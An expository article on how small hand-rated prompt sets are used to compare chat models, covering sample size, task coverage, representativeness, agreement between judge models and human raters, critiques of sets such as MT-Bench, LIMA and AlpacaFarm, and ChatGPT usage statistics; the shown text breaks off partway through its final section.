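# Small evaluation sets for chat models: sample size, task coverage and agreement with human ratings

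## What a small hand-rated set is asked to stand for

A hand-rated evaluation set is a fixed list of requests on which people judge chat models' answers. Developers often use only a few dozen to a few hundred requests, then draw conclusions about models that people use for letters, homework, code, medical questions and nearly anything else. Whether such a short list can support those conclusions is a sampling question, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from statistics and psychological test theory.

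The *prompt set* is the fixed list of prompts in the evaluation, where a prompt is whatever a user types to a model. The *target use* is the set of real requests the developer wants to draw conclusions about. The *task mix* of either set is the share of it that each kind of task makes up.

### Chat models and answers without a key

A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge collection of text to predict what comes next. After this first stage of training it is a *base model*, which can do little more than continue a text. It treats an instruction as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, so the line "Write a poem about autumn" may lead it to produce a page of further school assignments. Developers therefore train it again, on instructions paired with example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this step, *instruction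 tuning*, as a move from continuing text to responding to it. Many developers then add a stage in which people rank several answers to the same request and the model learns to give the kind they rank high; Türkoğlu (2026) gives a plain account of the sequence in *Large Language Models*. The same model can answer differently if its operator changes a hidden instruction or the amount of randomness, so strictly speaking, studies compare *systems*, meaning models together with their settings.

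Some requests have a right answer that a rater can look up, such as "Do tomatoes contain MSG?", one of the examples that *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives for eleven kinds of task. Other examples, such as "Write a poem about tacos" and a request for advice on buying a car, have no single right answer. Two good responses to such a request can differ in content, length and tone, so they can't be judged against a list of correct answers. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason why human judgement remains the standard for open-ended tasks.

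People give that judgement in two main forms. A rater can score a single answer, say from 1 to 5, and the system's result is its average score. Or a rater can compare two systems' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, sometimes on a finer scale from much worse to much better. Most comparison studies allow ties. The usual summary is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a system wins, with a tie commonly counted as half a win. The *preference margin* is the win rate's distance from one half, so a win rate of 60% is a margin of ten percentage points.

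Ties can change a win rate considerably, and their frequency depends on what raters are asked. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people hold conversations with pairs of chat models. When raters were asked to name the overall winner, 10% of comparisons ended in a tie; when they were asked about trust, ethics and safety, 65% did. If a tie counts as half a win, a system that won every decided comparison at that second rate would have a win rate of only 67.5%. A reported 60% can therefore reflect a modest lead or a very large one, depending on how many comparisons were tied.

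### Why the sets stay small, and what a judge model replaces

Rating by hand is slow. Lyu and colleagues collected human preferences on 438 prompts, with four pairs of answers for each, or 1,752 pairs in total. Four people rated every pair, and each rating took about three minutes. That is about 350 hours of work, or roughly $5,600 at the $16 an hour they paid. Before the rating began, they gave 50 candidates a qualification test to find 16 raters. They limited the number of pairs by comparing every answer with one from a fixed baseline system. Comparing ten systems with one another would take 45 pairs per prompt.

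A *judge model* is a language model that takes the human rater's place. It receives the prompt and one or two answers and returns a score or a verdict. Gao and colleagues split an automatic ranking into four parts: the prompts, the judge model, the form of the rating (a score or a choice), and the method of averaging. Using a judge model changes only the rater, so the prompt set is still as small or lopsided as before, although cheaper ratings make it easier to enlarge. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published tests of language models) from leading conferences up to 2024, and found human ratings in 13.0% of them and judge models in 17.1%.

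### From 120 prompts to "model A is better"

Suppose a company wants to compare two chat models, A and B. Four employees write 120 prompts, twenty for each of six kinds of task: emails, summaries, rewriting, brainstorming, factual questions and short pieces of code. Both models answer every prompt once. Three hired raters see the answers side by side, in shuffled order and without the models' names, and the majority decides. A wins 66 comparisons, B wins 42, and 12 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win, A's win rate is (66 + 6)/120, or 60%. The company then publishes "Model A is better than model B."

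The ratings directly establish only that, on those 120 prompts and under those settings, those three people more often preferred A's answers. Everything else in the published sentence is inference. Generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, is used to study this kind of inference. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026)
describes its subject as how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to other conditions that the researcher would have accepted just as readily. The company would have been equally happy with another 120 prompts and another three raters. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat the steps from a benchmark score to a broad claim as separate inferences, each with its own conditions. They borrow an older comparison of these inferences to the spans of a bridge, where the failure of one span may be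 enough to bring down the conclusion. The company's sentence relies on four such inferences.

The shortest step is *from these prompts to other prompts* of the same kinds. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are together sufficient for it: the systems are independent of the test items (they did not train on them, for instance), the items are independent draws from one population, and there are enough items. The company can check the first condition, at least for its own models. It has not met the second, because its employees wrote whatever came to mind, and four people in one office are likely to think of similar emails. This approach is probably common, since Bean and colleagues found random sampling of test items in only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

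Psycholinguists call this problem the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which Herbert Clark described in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells the thought experiment behind it. Two experimenters each pick some nouns and some verbs, then test many participants on them. One finds a significant difference in favour of the nouns, the other in favour of the verbs, and each takes the result as firm evidence about nouns and verbs in general. Their statistics accounted for variation among participants but not among words. A study that keeps adding raters for the same 120 prompts repeats the mistake.

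Generalizing *from these tasks to other tasks* is harder, and adding more prompts of the same six kinds doesn't help. The company's set has no translation, no long conversations and no questions about tables. Even within one subject, the source of the items can narrow the task in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a good score on those questions would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. To claim that a result extends to another kind of task, a developer needs evidence from that kind of task or a good argument that performance on the two is related.

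The step *from these raters to users* assumes that three contractors like what customers like. Türkoğlu notes that about 40 mostly English-speaking people supplied the ratings for InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, and that its developers themselves said the group did not represent everyone who would use or be affected by their models. Petrova and colleagues have since measured how much model rankings differ between groups of people. Across 28 models, a model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnicity and 1.5 for political affiliation. One model, Magistral Medium, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Some of this variation is probably noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, but a company whose raters are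 all under thirty should not expect users of other ages to prefer the same model. Replacing the three contractors with a judge model does not remove the problem, because the judge is also a rater with its own preferences.

The last step is *from these systems to future ones*. The company's sentence strictly concerns two systems, but in practice the company will reuse the prompt set on next year's models, perhaps with a judge model that it has checked against the raters. Both the prompts and the judge can become less useful as models improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judge models on answers from older, weaker systems and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On competition-style mathematics problems, every judge did worse on the newer answers. Those judges were fairly small and the problems had known solutions, so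 the size of the loss may not carry over to open-ended requests. If every system answers the prompts well, the gaps between answers shrink, as Brocai and Becker (2026) point out in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, and any rater, human or model, has little left to detect.

### What "representative" can mean

Developers often defend a prompt set by calling it representative. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace more than a century of dispute over the word. They find that its core meaning is the ability of one thing to stand for another, but that there is no agreement on what gives a thing that ability. Three meanings of the word matter for prompt sets.

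A set can copy the task mix of the target use. It can also offer *coverage*, meaning that every kind of task in the target use appears often enough for a developer to measure performance on it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, separate these two ideas and show that they conflict. Of the 108 papers they surveyed, which introduced datasets in one track of a large 2021 conference, 61% appealed to coverage, 14% to a matching mix, and 9% simply asserted that their data were representative. A set can also produce the same ranking of systems as the target use, whatever its prompts look like.

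A set can satisfy one of these and fail another. Suppose 70% of the requests to a library's chat model are searches for books, 29% concern opening hours and fines, and 1% come from people who want help with an official letter. A set of 100 prompts that copies this mix exactly lacks coverage, because it has only one prompt about a letter. No one can judge from a single prompt which system handles letters better, although that may be where a bad answer does most harm. Lyu and colleagues found the same problem in sets built from real conversations, which lean heavily towards a few tasks, so they gathered more than 100 prompts for each of their eleven kinds of task.

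Coverage can go wrong in the other direction. An insurance office uses a chat model for five kinds of task, and its test has twenty prompts for each. System A wins 40% of the comparisons on emails and 70% on each of the other four kinds, which gives it 64% overall and a clear victory. But emails make up 80% of the office's requests and the other kinds 5% each. Over the office's real work A wins only 46% of the time, and B is the better choice. Every task was there, and the set still ranked the two systems the wrong way round. (Had the office known its task mix, it could have weighted the five win rates accordingly and got the 46% from the same ratings.)

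If a developer has four systems, each larger than the last and better at everything, fifty programming puzzles will rank them correctly, even for customers who never write code. The ranking is correct even though the set has the wrong mix of tasks and almost no coverage. Something similar happened with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was long the main test of image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt its test images from scratch, models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the originals, but their order stayed the same. This kind of success depends on the systems as much as on the prompts. If the developer adds a fifth system trained mainly on code, the puzzles may rank it first when customers would rank it last.

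Requests differ in language, length, difficulty and tone as well as in task, and Chasalow and Levy note that no sample can match its population on every variable and every combination of variables. With 100 prompts, a developer can match two or three features at best. A developer who calls a set representative therefore needs to say which use it represents, in which respects, and what conclusion it is meant to support.

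### Agreement on answers and agreement on systems

Suppose the company now replaces its raters with a judge model and wants to know whether it can trust its scores. A *human-correlation study* tests an automatic score by comparing it with human ratings, and there are two different things to compare.

*Instance-level agreement* is how often the judge model's verdict on a single answer or pair of answers matches the human verdict. For *system-level correlation*, the researcher computes each system's average score or rank, once from the judge model's ratings and once from the human ratings, and measures how closely the two lists match. This takes a fair number of systems, because with only two, a random guess would put them in the right order half the time.

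The two measures can give different results because averaging removes some mistakes and keeps others. If a judge model errs at random, its errors favour each system about equally and largely cancel over many prompts. If it errs in one direction, for example by always preferring the system that writes the longest answers, the errors add up. Brocai and Becker isolated a related effect in a simulation. Their simulated judges all agreed with the human choice on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in how their mistakes were distributed. Some spread their mistakes evenly over all pairs, while others made more of them on pairs far apart in quality. The more a judge's mistakes were concentrated on those pairs, the worse its ranking matched the human one.

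Real judge models show a similar spread. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five of them 4,000 comparisons between nine chat systems. Each comparison already had a vote from a human user. They measured how well each judge's single verdicts agreed with the human votes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and how well its ranking of the systems correlated with the human ranking, where 1 is an identical order. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a poor 0.27 on single verdicts, yet its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.97. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.20 on verdicts and 0.78 on ranking, and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.05 and 0.22.

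Part of the low agreement on single verdicts must come from the human votes, since each comparison had only one. In the data of Lyu and colleagues, one rater's choice matched the most common choice of the other three only 67% of the time, ranging from about 60% on open questions to 74% on reasoning about numbers. A judge model that matches people on two thirds of pairs may therefore be doing about as well as another person would.

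A high system-level correlation can also be misleading, because a list that contains very good and very bad systems is easy to rank. When Gao and colleagues recomputed the agreement between automatic and human rankings using only pairs of systems with similar human ratings, it fell sharply for almost every judge model they tried. A developer checking whether this month's version beats last month's is usually comparing systems that are similarly close in quality.

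## What the well-known small sets contained and how they were rated

Later work keeps returning to a few small prompt sets from late 2022 to mid-2023. *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used 252 instructions, written to test a model trained on instructions it had generated itself. *Vicuna* (LMSYS, 2023), a blog post by university researchers introducing a chat model of that name, used 80 questions. A few months later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a successor to the Vicuna questions. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared chat models on 300 prompts, and *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) pooled 805 from five earlier sets. HREF (Lyu and colleagues) followed in 2024, partly as a criticism of such sets. Its row in the table covers only the prompts whose answers people rated.

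| Set | Prompts | Who wrote them | Task categories | Raters and scale | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 | Some of the authors | Several domains, no counts | Two of the prompt writers; grades A to D | Kappa 0.58 on four grades, 0.75 on acceptable or not |
| Vicuna questions | 80 | GPT-4; the team selected | 8, with 10 prompts each | No people; GPT-4 gave marks out of 10 | None |
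| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | The authors | 8, with 10 prompts each | 58 people, mostly graduate students; better answer or tie | 81% without ties, 63% with ties (first turn) |
| LIMA test prompts | 300 | Authors 230, Reddit users 70 | None | Crowd workers; better answer or neither | 82%, with half credit for some ties |
| AlpacaFarm | 805 | Pooled from five sets | None | 16 crowd workers; better answer, no ties | 66%, one rater against the majority of three |
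| HREF (rated part) | 438 | An existing dataset and hired experts | 11, about 40 prompts each on average | 16 crowd workers; better answer or tie | 67%, one rater against the most common choice of three |

### Prompts written by their own testers

Wang and colleagues wrote a new set because existing research collections were weighted towards classification, such as sorting texts under a few labels. Some of the authors listed areas where a language model might be useful, including email, social media, entertainment and programming. They then wrote instructions for each area and deliberately varied the length and format. They don't report how many instructions each area received.

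Two of the writers graded the answers from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid). They agreed on standards beforehand and saw the answers in random order, without model names and next to a reference answer. Wang and colleagues used the writers rather than outside raters because ordinary crowd workers couldn't judge tasks such as writing a program or translating formal logic into ordinary language. That is a fair reason, since a rater who can't check a program can only grade how it looks. But the choice left the same few people to decide what users would ask, what a good answer was and whether each answer was good enough. The published grades come from one rater, and the other's grades showed the same trends.

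Wang and colleagues put their model five percentage points behind an early version of InstructGPT when grades A and B counted as acceptable, a gap of about 13 answers on 252 prompts. The test was also similar to the 175 example tasks from which the model's training data was developed. Both came from the same laboratory, and the example tasks shared more wording with the 252 instructions than with an outside test collection (0.34 against 0.21 on a measure of shared word sequences). Wang and colleagues expect the gains from their training method to concentrate on common kinds of request and warn that the model may be brittle on unusual ones. The test set has no counts by task, so it can't be used to check this.

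The 300 LIMA test prompts have a similar history. Two groups of authors each wrote 250 prompts, inspired by their own interests or those of their friends. The first group's prompts were used for training and development. The test set combined the second group's prompts, minus 20 problematic ones, with 70 post titles from the Reddit forum AskReddit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there was "significant contact between the groups" beforehand and that their shared assumptions are visible in the data.

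Zhou and colleagues also looked at how far the test departed from the training examples. Of 50 test prompts chosen at random, 43 had a training example with a related format, such as advice or letter writing. They rated half of the 50 answers as excellent and six as failures. They then added 13 prompts with unfamiliar formats to the seven they already had. Of those 20 answers, 45% were excellent and 20%, or four answers, failed. They take this as a sign that the model generalises well, while noting the small sample. With so few answers, the data would also be compatible with a failure rate twice as high on unfamiliar tasks.

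Zhou and colleagues drew conclusions much broader than their test. Raters found the answers of LIMA, a model tuned on only 1,000 examples, equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. From results like this, the researchers inferred that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining and need little instruction tuning. The limitations they list are the effort of writing good examples and a lack of robustness compared with commercial products. They don't discuss whether 300 prompts of this kind can support a conclusion about knowledge in general.

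*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested LIMA's approach on narrower tasks by comparing a model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one tuned on a similar number of examples of the task itself. On school mathematics problems, the LIMA-tuned model got 14.7% right and the mathematics-tuned model 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging with LIMA's rating instructions, preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the other model's in 0.24%. A developer who had only these win rates would have picked the less accurate model. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o preferred the task-tuned model by 57% to 20%, in line with its higher accuracy. No people rated these answers, so the mathematics win rates may depend a good deal on the choice of judge.

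### Eight categories of ten

LMSYS created the Vicuna questions because the best chat models already answered the Self-Instruct prompts so well that people had trouble telling the models' answers apart. The team chose eight categories, including roleplay, coding/mathematics and Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up). It had GPT-4 generate questions and kept ten per category. GPT-4 also scored the answers, and the set initially had no human ratings.

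In the post's headline, LMSYS claimed that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with an asterisk leading to the words "a fun and non-scientific evaluation". The percentage is a ratio of total scores. Over the 80 questions, Vicuna scored 638 points and ChatGPT 693, or 92%. Such a ratio means little. In another comparison from the same results, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers to those of LLaMA-13B, Vicuna's base model, on more than 90% of the questions. LLaMA-13B still scored 513 points to Vicuna's 694, which by the same arithmetic gives it 74% of Vicuna's quality. LMSYS conceded that GPT-4 judged coding and mathematics poorly and that the method was not yet rigorous.

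MT-Bench kept the format of eight categories with ten questions each, but people wrote the questions and rated the answers. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), the team derived the new categories from users' prompts after two months of running Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The categories are writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge of the sciences, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. Each received ten questions regardless of how often users made that kind of request. The team also favoured difficult questions that would separate strong models from weak ones.

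Each MT-Bench question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The second turns revealed differences between models that would not have shown up in a single-turn set. With GPT-4 as the judge, one open model, WizardLM-13B, fell from an average of 7.1 out of 10 on first turns to 5.6 on second turns, while GPT-4 stayed at about 9.

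Zheng and colleagues generated answers from six systems and paid 58 people $20 for every 20 questions they rated, or about $35 an hour. Six systems make 15 pairs, so 80 questions with two turns give 2,400 possible comparisons. The raters cast about 3,000 votes, an average of little more than one per comparison. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the website displayed GPT-4's reasoning and asked what the rater thought of it. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as GPT-4 helping people judge better, but the raters may equally have deferred to a confident explanation, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

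The main claim was that GPT-4 matches human preferences as well as people match one another. On first turns, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The six systems compared ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which won only 2% of its coding comparisons. GPT-4 and the raters agreed about 70% of the time on pairs of systems with similar win rates and nearly always on the most unequal pairs, so agreement would have been lower with the same questions and judge if the six systems had been closer in quality.

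Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that MT-Bench largely ignores safety and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity in a single verdict. LMSYS also seems to have been concerned about the set's size, as its launch post announced that it was already working on a version with 1,000 questions.

### Five ways to count agreement

The figures in the last column of the table can't be ranked against one another. Self-Instruct's figure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. The others are plain percentages, calculated with different rules for ties.

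Agreement rates depend heavily on how ties are counted. MT-Bench's 63% and 81% come from the same first-turn votes, but the higher figure leaves out every pair of votes that includes a tie, which removes a third of them (479 pairs remain out of 721). Chance agreement also rises, from 33% with three options to 50% with two. In the LIMA study, two raters earned half a point when only one of them chose a tie. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement on 50 examples, so each percentage could be off by about eleven points either way. The difference between agreement among crowd workers (82%) and among authors (78%) is well within that margin. They offered GPT-4's 78% agreement with the crowd as proof that it was on a par with people, but the differences between that figure and the human ones are also within the margin.

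In AlpacaFarm and HREF, the human agreement figure is how often one rater matches the majority of three others. Both studies selected their raters with a test. AlpacaFarm kept the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with its authors' own ratings more than 70% of the time. This excludes careless raters, but also careful ones whose taste differs from the authors', so the agreement among those who remain is partly a result of the selection. When a developer reports that a judge model agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, the human standard may be 63%, 67% or 81%, depending on how agreement was counted.

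### AlpacaFarm's pool and the check against a live demo

Dubois and colleagues wanted prompts that resembled real use. They had logs from a public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. The demo's terms of use didn't allow them to publish the logs, so they used them as a guide for combining existing public sets. The combined set has 252 instructions from Self-Instruct, 188 from the Open Assistant project, 156 from the test set of the chat model Koala, 129 from Anthropic's test of helpfulness, and the 80 Vicuna questions.

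The mix of prompts in a pool like this reflects the choices of everyone who contributed. Wang and colleagues wrote 31% of the 805 instructions and GPT-4 wrote another 10%, and each source counts towards the average in proportion to its size. The instructions have no task labels. Dubois and colleagues charted the main verbs to show the variety of the instructions, but this gives little indication of how many prompts ask for, say, code or medical advice.

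They tested the pool, which most makers of prompt sets had not done. They picked 200 instructions by hand from the demo's logs, leaving out any that contained personal details or unsafe content or were about the chatbot itself. They then ran eleven systems on both these 200 prompts and the 805. Thirteen simulated raters, made from OpenAI models with varied prompts, compared each system's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The win rates on the two sets correlated with an r² of 0.97, meaning that a straight-line fit from one set of win rates accounts for 97% of the variation in the other.

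This is evidence that systems rank much the same on the pool as on the demo's prompts, whatever the mix of tasks in each. The evidence is weaker than the r² of 0.97 suggests, mainly because the systems were so unequal. On the pool, simulated win rates ran from 11% for the untuned LLaMA 7B to 79% for GPT-4. Those two, together with ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, account for about 95% of the variance. The other seven were all variants of LLaMA 7B and lay within about ten points of one another. If the four outliers had kept their win rates on the demo prompts but the seven variants had fallen in an unrelated order, the r² would still have been about 0.9. The check is therefore much less useful than it seems for a developer choosing among variants of one model.

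The check also involved no human ratings. On the pool itself, simulated raters preferred ChatGPT in 61% of comparisons and crowd workers preferred it in 53%. An error of this kind can raise the correlation. If the simulated raters favour long answers, as Dubois and colleagues found they did, systems that write long answers gain on both prompt sets, and the two lists agree more closely. The check was also not fully independent, because the demo's logs had guided the selection of prompts for the pool.

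Dubois and colleagues concluded only that the pool can stand in for "simple demo interactions". In their limitations, they add that even the demo's instructions were fairly simple and single-turn, that they tuned all their models from the same starting point, and that their human ratings came from 13 crowd workers who seemed to prefer longer answers.

### HREF's eleven kinds of task

Lyu and colleagues also criticised how researchers had used these sets, or samples of real conversations, to decide which judge model to trust and how to correct its biases. If the prompts mostly cover a few kinds of task, those decisions are based mostly on the same few kinds. For their own agreement data, they took eight kinds of task from the list used for InstructGPT, such as brainstorming, summarising and answering questions, and added three that involve scientific texts. They drew answers from 32 models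 and balanced them so that half were longer than the baseline system's answer and half were shorter.

GPT-4's agreement with the raters varied widely by task. It matched them on 69% of pairs for rewriting but only 49% for open questions (factual questions with no text supplied), which is no better than picking an answer at random. Always picking the shorter answer matched the raters on 62% of open questions, slightly more often than another human rater did (60%), but on only 44% of brainstorming pairs. A judge model tested mostly on brainstorming and creative writing could therefore seem reliable and still be useless for factual questions. Each task has about 160 pairs on average, so its figure could be off by eight points or more, but this error doesn't explain the 20-point gap between rewriting and open questions.

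Lyu and colleagues chose the rating method that worked best for each kind of task. This combination agreed with human raters on 69.4% of pairs, compared with 66.2% for the best judge model used alone. They chose the methods using the same 438 prompts on which they report this gain, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. They then had experts write 4,258 prompts, which they keep private, and used the combined method to rank 37 models on them.

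That ranking's results for open questions are hard to believe. GPT4All-13B, a small model from 2023 that tied for 32nd place overall, won 90% of its open-question comparisons with the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, while Mistral Large, which tied for first overall, won 59%. The combined method scores answers to open questions by their similarity to a human-written answer, which may favour brief answers. If so, using eleven task types with over a hundred prompts each did not prevent a bad measurement, though reporting the task types separately made it visible. Lyu and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn requests and comparisons between pairs of answers.

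### What remains in use

Several of these sets were later reused with a model as judge instead of human raters. Within months, *LIMIT* (2023) reran the 300 LIMA prompts with GPT-4 as the only judge. The 805 AlpacaFarm instructions, which include the Self-Instruct and Vicuna prompts, became AlpacaEval, a much more widely used test. In AlpacaEval's second version, GPT-4 Turbo both judges the answers and supplies the answers they are compared against. Later experiments replace AlpacaEval's prompts with those of Arena-Hard, a newer set drawn from Chatbot Arena, to test how much the prompts affect a ranking.

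Publishing AlpacaEval has made it less trustworthy as a test. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work that found significant portions of it in a large public collection of chats that developers may use for training. A model that has trained on the test prompts violates the condition that systems be independent of the items, and adding more raters does not correct this.

MT-Bench remains a standard reference in 2026. *FairJudge* (2026) names it and Chatbot Arena as frameworks that established how to evaluate at scale. This citation doesn't show that developers still use the 80 questions to choose between current models. The scores would have little room to separate those models, because GPT-4 already averaged 8.99 out of 10 in June 2023 and a better model could score only about one point higher.

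## What records of use show about the tasks people bring

In 2022 and 2023, researchers writing small evaluation sets had at best the logs of one demo or two months of Chatbot Arena prompts to show what people ask chat models. Far larger records now exist, so a developer can compare a prompt set with actual use. But the records differ, sometimes by a factor of two or more, so the developer has to decide which one to match.

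### ChatGPT's task mix in 2025

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and mid-2025 and took one user message from each. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, classified each message into one of 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. The model was also given up to ten earlier messages, because many requests are unclear without context. A set of self-contained prompts leaves out requests like the researchers' example, "10 more", sent after a request for cultural activities to do with teenagers.

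By mid-2025, 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, or advice fitted to the person asking. Writing and seeking information each made up 24%. A request for a marathon training plan counts as practical guidance, while a question about the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon counts as seeking information because the answer is the same for everyone. Multimedia, mostly making and analysing images, made up just over 7%, and technical help about 5%.

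The researchers also give shares for narrower categories over the whole year. Tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of messages, general how-to advice 8.5%, programming 4.2%, mathematical calculation 3%, and data analysis 0.4%. A set of 250 prompts with this mix would have about 25 tutoring requests, ten or eleven programming tasks, seven or eight calculations and one data analysis task. Coding and mathematics together make up a quarter of the questions in MT-Bench.

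In about two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change a text they supplied, such as by editing, translating or summarising it. These requests made up roughly 16% of all messages in mid-2025. To test how a model handles them, a developer needs believable drafts with believable faults, which take longer to produce than a one-line instruction.

Work-related messages have a different mix of tasks. In July 2025, about 40% of them were for writing and just over 10% were for technical help. A developer whose customers are office workers would get the wrong mix by using the overall figures.

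The sample excludes business, enterprise and education accounts, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, users who gave their age as under 18, and everyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. It also excludes deleted conversations. Leaving out teenagers probably makes the 10.2% for tutoring too low, and leaving out company accounts probably does the same to the share of work. The effect of deletions and refusals is harder to guess, though people may be more likely to delete a conversation about their health than one about a recipe.

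No researcher read any of the messages, so nobody could check the labels directly. Chatterji and colleagues instead compared the classifier's labels with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to publication, and found a high correlation. But WildChat's conversations come from a third-party chatbot that runs on OpenAI's models, so the classifier may be more or less accurate on messages from ChatGPT users.

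### How the mix had changed by September 2026

OpenAI now publishes such figures regularly, in a data programme called Signals. OpenAI (2026) launched it in February, and OpenAI based the first version on 100,000 messages a month. The October version uses a million a month and the same classification instructions as the 2025 paper. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 of its files and reports these shares:

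| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data* that seeking information now accounts for about one message in five, close to the share for writing. Southern finds a smaller rise than Chatterji and colleagues (2025), who found an increase from 14% to 24% in a year. The two series also differ for July 2024, for which the 2025 paper puts writing at 36% and technical help at 12%, so a developer shouldn't give much weight to a difference of one or two percentage points.

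The larger changes are enough to make a fixed set out of date. A set of 100 prompts that matched the July 2024 mix would have 34 for writing, 13 or 14 for technical help and two for multimedia. Matching the September 2026 mix would take 21, five and nine. Reweighting the old results could correct for the surplus of writing prompts, but two multimedia prompts are too few to measure how well a system handles images.

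Most of this change happened in the first year. Writing had already fallen to 24% by July 2025 and technical help to about 5%, so a set made that summer would have become much less outdated. Developers can't tell in advance how much requests will change in a given year. New features are one cause of sudden change. Chatterji and colleagues found a jump in multimedia requests in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image generation, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) links a further rise to another image model released in April 2026. Records of use can only contain requests that people thought worth trying at the time.

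Requests for a task can increase even as their share of traffic falls. ChatGPT's consumer traffic grew from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later. Technical help lost more than half its share over roughly that period, yet the number of such requests must have more than doubled. Some programming also moved out of the record. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that people increasingly program with code editors and autonomous agents that use the models outside ChatGPT. Signals excludes Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use. A developer who cut programming prompts to 4% of an evaluation set because of these records might therefore underrepresent work that customers still do with the models through other tools.

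The age mix of users also changed. Rijo reports that the share of messages sent by adults aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% in July 2024 to 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. Petrova and colleagues found that model rankings vary with the age of the raters, so an ageing user base could change which system people prefer even if the tasks stayed the same.

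Chatterji and colleagues compared people who had signed up at different times and found that the falling share of work messages came mainly from existing users changing their habits, rather than from new users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many of 53 kinds of task as in their first four weeks. Some of that growth was bound to happen because the count is cumulative. Still, a company whose customers stay the same can't assume that they will keep bringing the same mix of tasks.

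### Work requests and job titles

Signals also sorts work messages by activity, using a US government database of what people do in their jobs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) introduces data on 165 of these activities, such as preparing teaching materials and analysing business data, in nearly 100 countries. A set of 100 prompts is too small to include one for each activity.

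People use chat models much more for some activities than for others. Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026) reports that decisions made up 21.6% of work requests in the United States. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, and computer tasks fell to 6.7%. So work use has moved away from the programming and technical questions that are easiest to mark as right or wrong.

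An evaluation set written from the job descriptions of its intended users can miss tasks they bring to a chat model. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), which draws on more than 800,000 messages from US users, estimates that 16.8% of work-related messages concerned tasks that belong to another occupation. Among messages specific to some occupation, the figure was 43.5%. For example, a salesperson may ask for help with a dataset that would once have gone to an analyst. A set built from the salesperson's job description would miss this request, and the salesperson is badly placed to notice a wrong answer to it.

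### Why the records disagree

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides a check from outside the company, using ChatGPT conversations that people in the United States agreed to share with researchers. It covers 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. A language model read the person's side of each conversation and chose the main subject from a list of 28. Health was the most common subject, at 10.2% of conversations, ahead of both work and making images.

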